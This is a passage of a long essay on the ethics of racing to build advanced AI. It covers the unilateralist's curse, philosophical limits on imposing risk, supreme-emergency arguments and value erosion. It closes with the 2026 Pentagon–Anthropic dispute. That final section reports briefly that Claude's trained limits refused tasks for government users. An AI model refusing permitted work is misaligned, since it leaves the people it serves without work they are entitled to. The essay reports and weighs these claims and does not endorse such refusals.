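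The argument can fail if a careful developer even modestly underestimates its own risk. In the earlier example, the careful developer lowered the total risk by three points because its own risk was 10%. If that risk is really 18%, it lowers the total by only 0.6 points, and it will do more harm than good if it raises the other developers' risk by even one point.

Money makes the error more likely. In the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he was willing to take shares in a company whose models he might one day have to call unsafe. An Anthropic employee said that owning shares had almost no effect on his decisions. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said he would take the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his and his family's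 security.

Others in the discussion thought that spending every day with colleagues who hold the same belief may distort judgement more than owning shares does. Coxon described something like this, saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Exaggerating how bad a rival is skews the comparison in the same way as exaggerating one's own caution. A developer that makes this argument should therefore give outsiders the evidence to compare it with its rivals, and say what result would persuade it to stop.

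### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if developers were free of self-interest, some would underestimate the danger by chance. Suppose five of them each study whether a system is safe enough to build. It isn't, but each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of many people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic person makes the decision, and that person is also the most likely to be mistaken. If three of the five developers had to agree first, the chance of going ahead would be under 1%.

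These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. A vote would therefore give less protection than the example suggests.

The curse makes replaceability more believable as a prediction, because if many companies could build a dangerous system, one of them probably will. It also gives each company a reason to doubt its own judgement. A developer that wants to go ahead when others with the same evidence are holding back should suspect that it has made a mistake. If it goes ahead because it expects some company to build the system anyway, it may be the company that makes that prediction come true.

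A rule that lets any one developer block a project has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic developer could stop something safe and useful. Requiring several independent judges to agree avoids both extremes. A voluntary pause doesn't avoid both, because it lasts only until the most optimistic company decides to leave.

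## Ask whether anyone may impose this risk

Several independent judges would make fewer mistakes than one optimistic company, but their agreement wouldn't by itself entitle them to risk other people's lives. The objection from principle is that each of us has a claim against anyone who exposes us to a chance of death, and that a net benefit to everyone else doesn't cancel that claim.

Suppose that a developer skips a safety measure to stay ahead and accepts a 5% chance that its system will kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 400 million deaths. Suppose the developer calculates that going ahead is still better on balance, because it expects a worse outcome if its rival wins. There is still the question of whether it may impose that risk on everyone else.

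### Killing people and risking their lives

In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), she held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with weapons. She agreed that, given what the Allies were trying to achieve, the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, but she denied that this made dropping them permissible.

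An AI developer isn't trying to kill anyone, and Anscombe treated unintended deaths differently from intended ones. If a commander attacks munitions factories as carefully as possible, the attack will certainly kill some bystanders, but she didn't call that murder. But she added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder." Her example came from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that British bombers had broken the dykes in Zeeland to trap some retreating German soldiers, drowning the people who lived there.

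Her rule against murder therefore doesn't condemn the developer outright, but her condition about care is a problem for it, because a developer can't say it took all the care it could if it skipped the test that would have shown how dangerous its system is. Feeling confident isn't enough either. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines someone who has checked a revolver and says they know it is empty. If another person then points it at the checker's head and asks to pull the trigger, the checker can reasonably refuse, because how sure we need to be depends on what happens if we are wrong.

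The company in the secret vaccine test also wronged the residents by using them, since it had to expose the town to learn whether the vaccine worked. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same charge against AI developers. It appeals to Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means, and concludes that "strategic pressure does not confer moral permission." A developer that releases a poorly tested system to find out from the public what is wrong with it is much closer to the vaccine company than one that trains a dangerous system in private. The private developer endangers bystanders but doesn't use them, because it gains nothing from the danger to them.

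### Why nobody can ban all risk

If our right not to be killed covered every chance of being killed, nobody would be allowed to drive. The writer Nicholas Decker makes this point in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* against people who oppose AI on principle. He argues that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, because we let people drive when they may run someone over and chat with friends when they may pass on a fatal flu. In his view, anyone who replies that the risk from AI is larger is now arguing about numbers and has "acceded to consequentialism."

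Decker is right about driving, and Hansson agrees that a strict ban on imposing risk would make human society impossible. But a person can care about probabilities without being a consequentialist. A consequentialist uses them to work out a total for everyone, while someone who believes in constraints can use them to judge how much one person has to bear. Imposing a 5% risk on a stranger is the same as firing a revolver at them with one bullet in its twenty chambers. We can say that this is too much to impose on anyone, without accepting that enough benefit to others would justify it.

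The risks also differ enormously in size. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. At that rate, an average person's risk of dying in a road accident would take more than 300 years to reach 5%.

It is much harder to say where the line falls between those two risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking the risk is itself a violation, and found no principled answer. One could call an act wrong if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm exceeds some cut-off. But people who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If they accept no minimum for harms that are sure to happen, they have no obvious basis for setting one for harms that only might.

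This difficulty is serious for a developer imposing a one-in-a-million risk, but less so for one imposing a 5% risk. Anscombe thought it absurd to argue that being unable to draw a line exactly is a reason not to draw one, since some acts fall well to one side wherever we put it.

### Paying for the risk

One way to allow driving but forbid Russian roulette is to make people pay for the dangers they create. Nozick considers three rules for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone it harms, or allow it if the person compensates everyone it puts at risk.

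Nozick first explains why compensating people for a harm doesn't always make it permissible to harm them. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells them, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises the same $2,000, they will spend the month in fear. Many people would live with that fear but never be attacked, so nobody would pay them for it. Some harms may also be impossible to compensate, and Nozick thinks death is the hardest case.

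The developer can't use the second rule, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive the money. The third rule would be far too expensive. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life implies about $10 million for someone with 40 years left, so compensation for a 5% risk of death would be $500,000. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $170 trillion, more than five times what the American economy produces in a year, and the developer would also have to pay everyone in the rest of the world. Many people would want far more than $500,000 to accept so large a risk.

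The remaining option is to prohibit the risky activity. Nozick thinks people who forbid a normal activity to make themselves safer sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. If a town stops a man with epilepsy from driving, it should help with his taxi fares. But he says the neighbours of a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping a profitable and very dangerous manufacturing process. An AI company that has to keep a safety measure is in the factory owner's position, since it can still make money in safer ways. This conclusion is striking because Nozick was a libertarian who wanted the state to do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

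### A fair share of dangers and benefits

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. He doesn't think a better expected outcome overall is enough. In his example, a factory has a gas leak, and the only available repairman has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. If the factory releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each face a 0.1% risk of death. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas causes ten, so expected value favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him.

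He also questions the usual reason for relying on averages, that luck evens out. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will actually survive each year. Luck can't even out after a nuclear war or extinction by AI, because there would be no later years in which to be luckier.

Hansson then looks for a better rule by trying out several:

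1. Nobody may face a risk unless they personally gain more from it. This would end all traffic, because people gain nothing from most strangers' journeys.
2. People may also face a risk if they share it with others and gain from the arrangement. You accept my driving because I accept yours. But this covers only exchanges of the same kind of risk.
3. People may face different risks if the whole system works to their advantage. Someone can live near a factory whose products they never buy, while using goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's air.
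4. The system must also be fair. Otherwise a lower class could do all the dangerous work and end up only slightly better off than if there were no society at all.

He settles on the last rule, under which a risk has to belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person who bears it. Ordinary driving comes reasonably close to meeting it. The developer's 5% risk would be hard to justify under either part of the rule. Most people might gain if AI cured diseases and the developer shared the cures, but winning a race doesn't guarantee either. The system would also have to be fair. The developer's shareholders would take most of the profit while a farmer in Kenya bore the same 5% risk, with no comparable risk to impose in return. A child would also stand to lose more than an old person. A 5% chance of death takes an average of three and a half years from someone with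 70 years left, and six months from someone with ten.

If AI killed everyone, the executives developing it would die too, whereas a factory owner who lives upwind avoids his own pollution. A developer could come closer to justifying the risk by sharing its profits and medicines widely and by accepting safety rules that someone else writes. An official who justifies the risk by the need for American leadership offers very little to a farmer in Kenya, who is also exposed to it.

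### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism gives each person an even stronger position. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. Small benefits to many people therefore can't add up to outweigh a great loss to one. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare billions of people a mild headache, we should save Ann.

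For acts that impose risks, Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed judging each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the proposal with Frick's example. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the second is worth 9.99. Frick would choose the second, because we could tell every child's parents that it was the better bet for their child.

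To apply this to the developer, we compare the strongest complaint against going ahead with the strongest complaint against waiting. A healthy person can complain that going ahead gives them a 5% chance of dying. But a patient who will die this year without a new treatment could have a stronger complaint against waiting, if going ahead would raise her chance of survival by much more than five percentage points. This would be true however few such patients there were. Frick's test could therefore support the humanitarian version of the race argument, if someone can show that going ahead a few months sooner would save her.

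The national version of the argument does worse on this test. In the original example, skipping the safety measure was 0.7 points better than keeping it for an American who valued a safe Chinese win at 40, but 2.5 points worse for someone in Kenya who valued that win at 80. The Kenyan has the stronger complaint, so the developer should keep the measure. That would be true even if Americans outnumbered everyone else by a thousand to one, because contractualists don't add complaints together.

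Rüger thinks Frick's version has unacceptable results. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one hostage whose glass won't stop a bullet, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with permanent scars. Each scarred hostage's life would be worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. The expected value for each hostage is 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under Frick's version you let the hostage in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why the answer should depend on whether the boxes are opaque.

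His objection matters for AI disasters short of extinction. A system that was certain to kill a million people, chosen at random from around the world, would give each of us only a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. On Frick's test, a fairly modest benefit to everyone could justify it. Rüger prefers to look at what happens to the people harmed, which would give the million victims a much stronger complaint. But that approach is hard to apply to the 5% case, in which most likely nobody dies and there are no victims to consider.

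### Has anyone agreed to it?

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A surgeon may take a 5% risk with a patient's life because the patient has agreed to the operation, but operating on an unwilling patient would be wrong even if the odds were excellent.

Asking everyone for permission is impossible, and requiring it would give each person a veto. Hansson points out that anyone could then forbid others to drive or to heat their houses with coal. One alternative is to consider what people would agree to if they were asked. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but his only evidence is that people take small risks every day for lesser pleasures. His claim also doesn't fit the national version of the argument, because the people who make it promise victory over China and few of them mention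 immortality.

A more realistic standard is political consent. Legislatures approve nuclear power stations that some voters oppose, and we don't usually think this wrongs those voters, because they can campaign against the decision and vote for someone else. A company's board has no such authority. Even a vote in Congress would leave out children and the 96% of people who live in other countries. There may also be limits on what a majority can approve. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the human right to life, which it treats as the source of the other rights. It adds that human rights law permits the use of AI and may even favour it where it helps people enjoy their rights.

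The best-known demand for public consent came in October 2025, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The full text, given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The signatories ranged from the AI scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

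The statement is better for requiring both conditions, since a popular project can still be dangerous. But it doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, whether Americans can give it on behalf of Indians, or what a country should do if a rival ignores the prohibition. People who make the race argument care most about that last case.

Polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) also thought AI was advancing too quickly in a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* that ran from 29 May to 1 June. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those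 least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was advancing too quickly, and 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

These questions don't mention a rival, so a supporter of racing could say that people forgot about China. When another Fox News poll asked voters to choose, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is appealing, and voters who wanted both care and a lead had to pick one. Even so, the poll gives little support to a politician who says that the public wants to win at the expense of safety.

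The Future of Life Institute asked more specific questions, but it also campaigns on the issue. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the key terms. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who didn't choose the fastest option may have been unsure or wanted something in between.

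None of these polls asked people whether they would accept a 5% chance that everyone dies to keep China from winning. The polls are good evidence that the public hasn't agreed to the present pace, but weaker evidence of what people would refuse if someone explained the alternatives.

### When a constraint gives way

A person can accept everything so far and still defend the developer. Few people think that constraints hold whatever the consequences. Anscombe did, and complained that her opponents kept asking whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand wasn't enough. Theories that include constraints are called deontological, and threshold deontology is the view that a constraint gives way once the harm from keeping it becomes great enough. On this view, we may not kill one person to save two or even ten, but we may do so to save a large enough number.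 Nozick left open whether the rights he defended would have to yield to prevent a catastrophe.

The threshold may be hard to reach when the risk falls on everyone. Suppose an act that endangers innocent people has to save at least a hundred lives for each expected death. A 5% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Even if the act saved everyone from certain death, it would save only 20 lives for each expected death. On this version of the view, the developer could meet the threshold only by counting future generations.

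That calculation may also count against acceptable risks, since hardly anyone would object to a 5% risk if the only alternative were certain extinction. When the people at risk are the same people the act protects, emergency surgery on an unconscious patient is a better comparison. A developer could use this defence if skipping the safety measure lowered everyone's total chance of death, but in the original example skipping it raised that chance from 9.5% to 13.6%.

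The political theorist Michael Walzer described a more demanding exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which he called a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. Walzer thought that in ordinary wars, armies may not attack civilians even to avoid defeat. A community may break this rule only if it faces a danger that is both imminent and of a terrible kind, such as enslavement or massacre.

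Walzer's example was the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain stood nearly alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. Walzer thought, with some hesitation, that its leaders could then justify attacking cities, but he thought this justification ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. Yet the bombing grew heavier, and it killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. The large majority died after the emergency had passed.

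The political philosopher John Rawls accepted the exception in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought it might have applied until the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, but the bombing of Dresden two years later came plainly too late to qualify. He never extended it to Hiroshima. Japan was losing the war by then, and he considered the atomic bombings grave wrongs.

Walzer didn't think that an emergency makes the act innocent. In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands," he described a politician whose police have captured a rebel leader. The rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, and the bombs are due to explode within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders the man tortured to find the bombs. Walzer thought that the politician might be right to give the order and would still be guilty of a wrong. A good politician would know and feel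 that he was guilty, and ideally would face some penalty.

### Is a Chinese lead a supreme emergency?

Whether the danger is terrible enough to pass this test depends on what a Chinese win would mean. A permanent dictatorship with an army of obedient robots, which Aschenbrenner fears, would be terrible enough, but lower American profits or a world that runs on Chinese software would not. Losing a military advantage would not be enough either, unless China was likely to use its own advantage for conquest. An official who says that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead has to mean that such a dictatorship would follow, and has to give reasons to expect it.

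Imminence is a bigger obstacle. By June 1940 the German army had reached the English Channel. In late 2026 the United States is still ahead, and there is little sign that the Chinese state is rushing to overtake it, so the danger looks terrible but not yet close. The best reply is that AI may not give as much warning as an army does. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a country that waits for certainty might have only weeks to respond. This is a fair reason to prepare and to decide in advance what evidence would count as an emergency. But if the mere possibility of sudden danger were enough, the test of imminence would not rule anything out.

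Walzer also assumed that Britain had no other way to fight. America can protect its lead in other ways, including export controls and better security against theft. It could also seek an agreement with China. Skipping a safety measure isn't a last resort while these options remain.

The wrong also differs in kind. Walzer described British leaders as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil." The bombers couldn't have destroyed humanity, however many Germans they killed. A developer that accepts a 5% risk of killing everyone is wagering one immeasurable evil against another, and the people it hopes to save are among those it may kill.

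Someone who still believes the emergency is real should act like the politician with dirty hands. They would tell the public what risk they were taking and wouldn't dismiss objectors as alarmists. They would bring the safety measure back as soon as the danger passed, and answer for the decision afterwards. Carlsmith comes fairly close to this attitude when he says no private company should be able to impose the risk his employer imposes. Politicians who say the predicted harms won't happen have no reason to think their hands are dirty.

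### Doubts about the exception

Some critics reject the idea of a threshold. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular figure would be arbitrary. If we may kill an innocent person to save a thousand people but not to save 999, the victim loses the right to life because one more stranger is in danger. Defenders can answer that many real boundaries are vague, and that we can tell a handful of people from a million without an exact cutoff. But a vague threshold gives officials little help in deciding whether to accept a 5% risk, and makes it easy for them to justify a decision they have already made.

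The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 2004 that the supreme emergency exception favours states. If a government may attack civilians to save its community, it is hard to see why a rebel movement that represents a persecuted people may not do the same. Walzer condemned terrorism, so he needed to explain why only states qualify. Coady thought it safer to allow nobody the exception. In the AI race, too, everyone could claim it. Chinese officials could say that American superintelligence threatens their country's survival, and each company could say that its rival threatens humanity.

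Emergencies also tend to last. Walzer himself wrote of nuclear deterrence that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." He thought threatening to destroy cities was wrong, but saw no practical alternative for countries that distrust each other. A defender of racing could say the same about AI, but deterrence works only as long as nobody carries out the threat. A company that skips a safety measure runs the risk itself, and does so again with each new model. If the emergency lasts as long as the rivalry, an exception meant for emergencies becomes the normal rule.

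In her pamphlet, Anscombe also objected to the claim that Truman had to drop the bombs because the alternative was a bloody invasion of Japan. She agreed that this was the alternative, but said this was only because the Allies had insisted on unconditional surrender and had paid little attention to signs that Japan wanted to negotiate. She called an unlimited aim in war "stupid and barbarous," because it can make almost any act look necessary. "Winning" the AI race is also an unlimited aim when nobody says what would count as winning. If the American aim were only to prevent China from dominating other countries by force, a government could pursue it in several ways and would need to skip far fewer safety measures.

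## Ask what winning this way would do to the winner

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to lead in AI so that a dictatorship can't use it to rule everyone else. The objection is that even a country with a limited aim, such as keeping its citizens free, may win the race in a way that gives up much of what it was defending.

The expected-value formula leaves this out because it fixes A, the value of a safe win by our side, at 100 however we win. In the original example, skipping the safety measure came out ahead by 0.7, so keeping the measure is better if skipping it also lowers A below about 99. The case for skipping depended on how much better our victory would be than the rival's, and that difference shrinks if our country becomes more like the rival.

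Many safety measures have little to do with freedom. A company that skips two weeks of testing may endanger people, but it doesn't make the country less democratic. The objection matters most when a country drops limits on what governments and companies may do to people, or when the race leads to secrecy and central control.

### Four ways to lose what you are defending

George Kennan gave the best-known warning about copying a rival's methods. In February 1946, when he was running the American embassy in Moscow, Washington asked him to explain Soviet behaviour. In his harsh reply, now called the Long Telegram, he said Soviet leaders ignored reason but respected force. He ended by saying that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping."

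Two years later, in 1948, Kennan helped to bring some of that about by proposing an office for secret operations abroad, which would spread propaganda, carry out sabotage and support underground resistance groups. He thought it might have nothing to do for years at a time, but its staff grew from about 300 in 1949 to more than 2,800 in 1952. He told a Senate committee in 1975 that the office "did not work out at all the way I had conceived it."

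Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but in 1973 a Senate committee found Truman's emergency still in force, along with three others, the oldest from 1933. The committee counted about 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers in an emergency. In 1978, Congress ended the powers that rested on these declarations. Until then they had continued by default, without anyone having to seize them or argue for keeping them.

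A long rivalry can also concentrate power in a few hands, as the political scientist Harold Lasswell described in *The Garrison State* (1941). Aircraft had put civilians in nearly as much danger as soldiers, so he expected governments that constantly feared war to organise all of society around it. He described a world in which "the specialists on violence are the most powerful group in society," displacing businessmen and politicians, whose skill is bargaining. Elections might continue only as ceremonies. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against, and the United States mostly escaped it. Aaron Friedberg argued in 2000 that Americans' distrust of central government had limited taxes, conscription and state control of industry during the Cold War.

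AI could weaken that protection. The obedient robots that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands could also help an elected president stay in office after losing an election.

The slowest change is in what people find acceptable. On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians from the air, which he called "inhuman barbarism." In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night and killed about 100,000 people, and few Americans protested. Commanders had gone from bombing factories to bombing the districts around them and then whole cities, and the public got used to each step without anyone announcing a new moral principle.

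### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no fixed limit on its power. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. All eight members at the October meeting advised against the effort, though in the same report they recommended producing more material for atomic bombs.

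Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the new bomb "might become a weapon of genocide." They answered the race argument by saying that building the bomb wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one. By holding back, they wrote, the United States could show that war might have limits.

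The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the bomb, and thought the United States could probably detect any test that broke the pledge. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They argued that nobody who believed in the dignity of each person, including people in enemy countries, could justify using it, and that its use would put the United States in "a bad moral position relative to the peoples of the world."

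Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. According to a State Department official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. In November 1952, the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb with some hydrogen fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

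Restraint might have failed, since Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb had begun before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the committee's advice didn't depend on Soviet goodwill, because the American atomic stockpile would still have deterred an attack. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that the United States could safely have waited.

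No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, and the United States remained a democracy, but the bomb affected American values in subtler ways. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. The Atomic Energy Commission based its final decision on his character and associations, but other scientists could see what had happened to a man who objected. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans, recalled that in 1961 the military expected an American first strike to kill roughly 600 million people, many of them in allied and neutral countries. That plan was far removed from Roosevelt's 1939 appeal to warring nations not to bomb civilians.

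### How competition wears values down

Truman at least made a decision. Competition can also wear values away when nobody decides that they should go. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes its title from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, explains how:

1. People compete for something, such as profit or military strength.
2. One competitor finds that it can get more of this by sacrificing something else it values.
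3. Others copy the sacrifice or fall behind.
4. Once everyone has made it, nobody is further ahead than before, and the thing they sacrificed is gone.

Allan Dafoe, who then led a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, described "value erosion" in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). People already worry that competition makes developers cut corners on safety, and Dafoe pointed out that it can also erode anything else people value that gets in the way of performance. He suggested privacy and relative equality as possible examples.

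An industry's standards can erode even if no company changes its policy. Suppose ten companies are the same size, and nine refuse to help governments spy on their own citizens. The tenth accepts the work and grows by 30% a year, while the others grow by 20%. After about 27 years, it is as large as the other nine together, so companies that accept such work make up half the industry, up from a tenth. The change will come sooner if investors press the nine to match their rival's growth. A law that bans all ten from doing the work stops this shift, because it removes the tenth company's advantage.

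Alexander gives several reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people care about. Societies often have resources to spare, there are physical limits to what they can demand of people, and competitors can agree on rules. Companies also have to please their customers. Competition sometimes favours good values too. Free countries attract talented immigrants, and rulers who need educated workers and willing soldiers have had reasons to treat them decently. If machines do most of the work and the fighting, rulers will have less reason to do so.

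### What erosion would look like

One sign would be an organisation dropping a limit and citing its rivals as the reason. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In the announcement, two executives wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead.

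That alone doesn't prove erosion, because people can change their minds for good reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people who had opposed military AI decided that democracies needed better weapons. One test is whether the company would restore the limit if its rivals had to accept it too. If it would, it dropped the limit because of competition; otherwise, it has probably changed its view.

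We would also expect organisations that keep a limit to lose business to those that don't, and abandoned limits not to return after the pressure eases. In politics, the equivalent signs are officials renewing exceptional powers without showing that they still need them, and polls in which people accept practices they used to reject. Evidence against erosion would include a company that keeps a costly limit and survives, or a legislature that turns a voluntary limit into law.

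### Amodei's rule about means

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." His rule for AI is close to Kennan's warning.

As The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* explains, he applied it to four tools that a dictatorship could use against its people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI that advises leaders on strategy. He completely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons and strategic AI to defend themselves, but worries about too few "fingers on the button." A handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

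Amodei's rule is much looser abroad. He wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside and to win what he calls the information war. Kennan's secret operations office had similar aims. A tool that an intelligence agency builds to watch or persuade foreigners will usually work on its own citizens too, so the rule depends on laws and officials to keep the two uses apart. The Decoder notes that Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants in the United States. The Decoder suggests that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home while he tries to defend democracy from enemies abroad, though supplying Claude this way doesn't break his rule.

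### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic had to decide how much it would give up to follow the rule. The military was already using Claude under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack a target without a person's decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

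Amodei gave a different reason for each, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies already buy data about people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a detailed record of nearly everyone's life. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported Anthropic in a brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which also argued that existing law falls short.

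Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them, and no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk," or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

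The government had serious reasons for refusing the limits. Hegseth and Trump argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not technology executives, should decide how the country fights. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but that commanders would have to call the company in real time to get one. No military would want to depend on such a call. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

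Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't change Claude or shut it down once the military has it. The Pentagon had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. Days after calling it a danger, the Pentagon was telling Amodei "we are very close here" about a new contract. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

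On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2-1 for the government in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions. He gave weight to the limits Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Lin had taken a different view of similar evidence. One agency whose requests Claude refused had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation.

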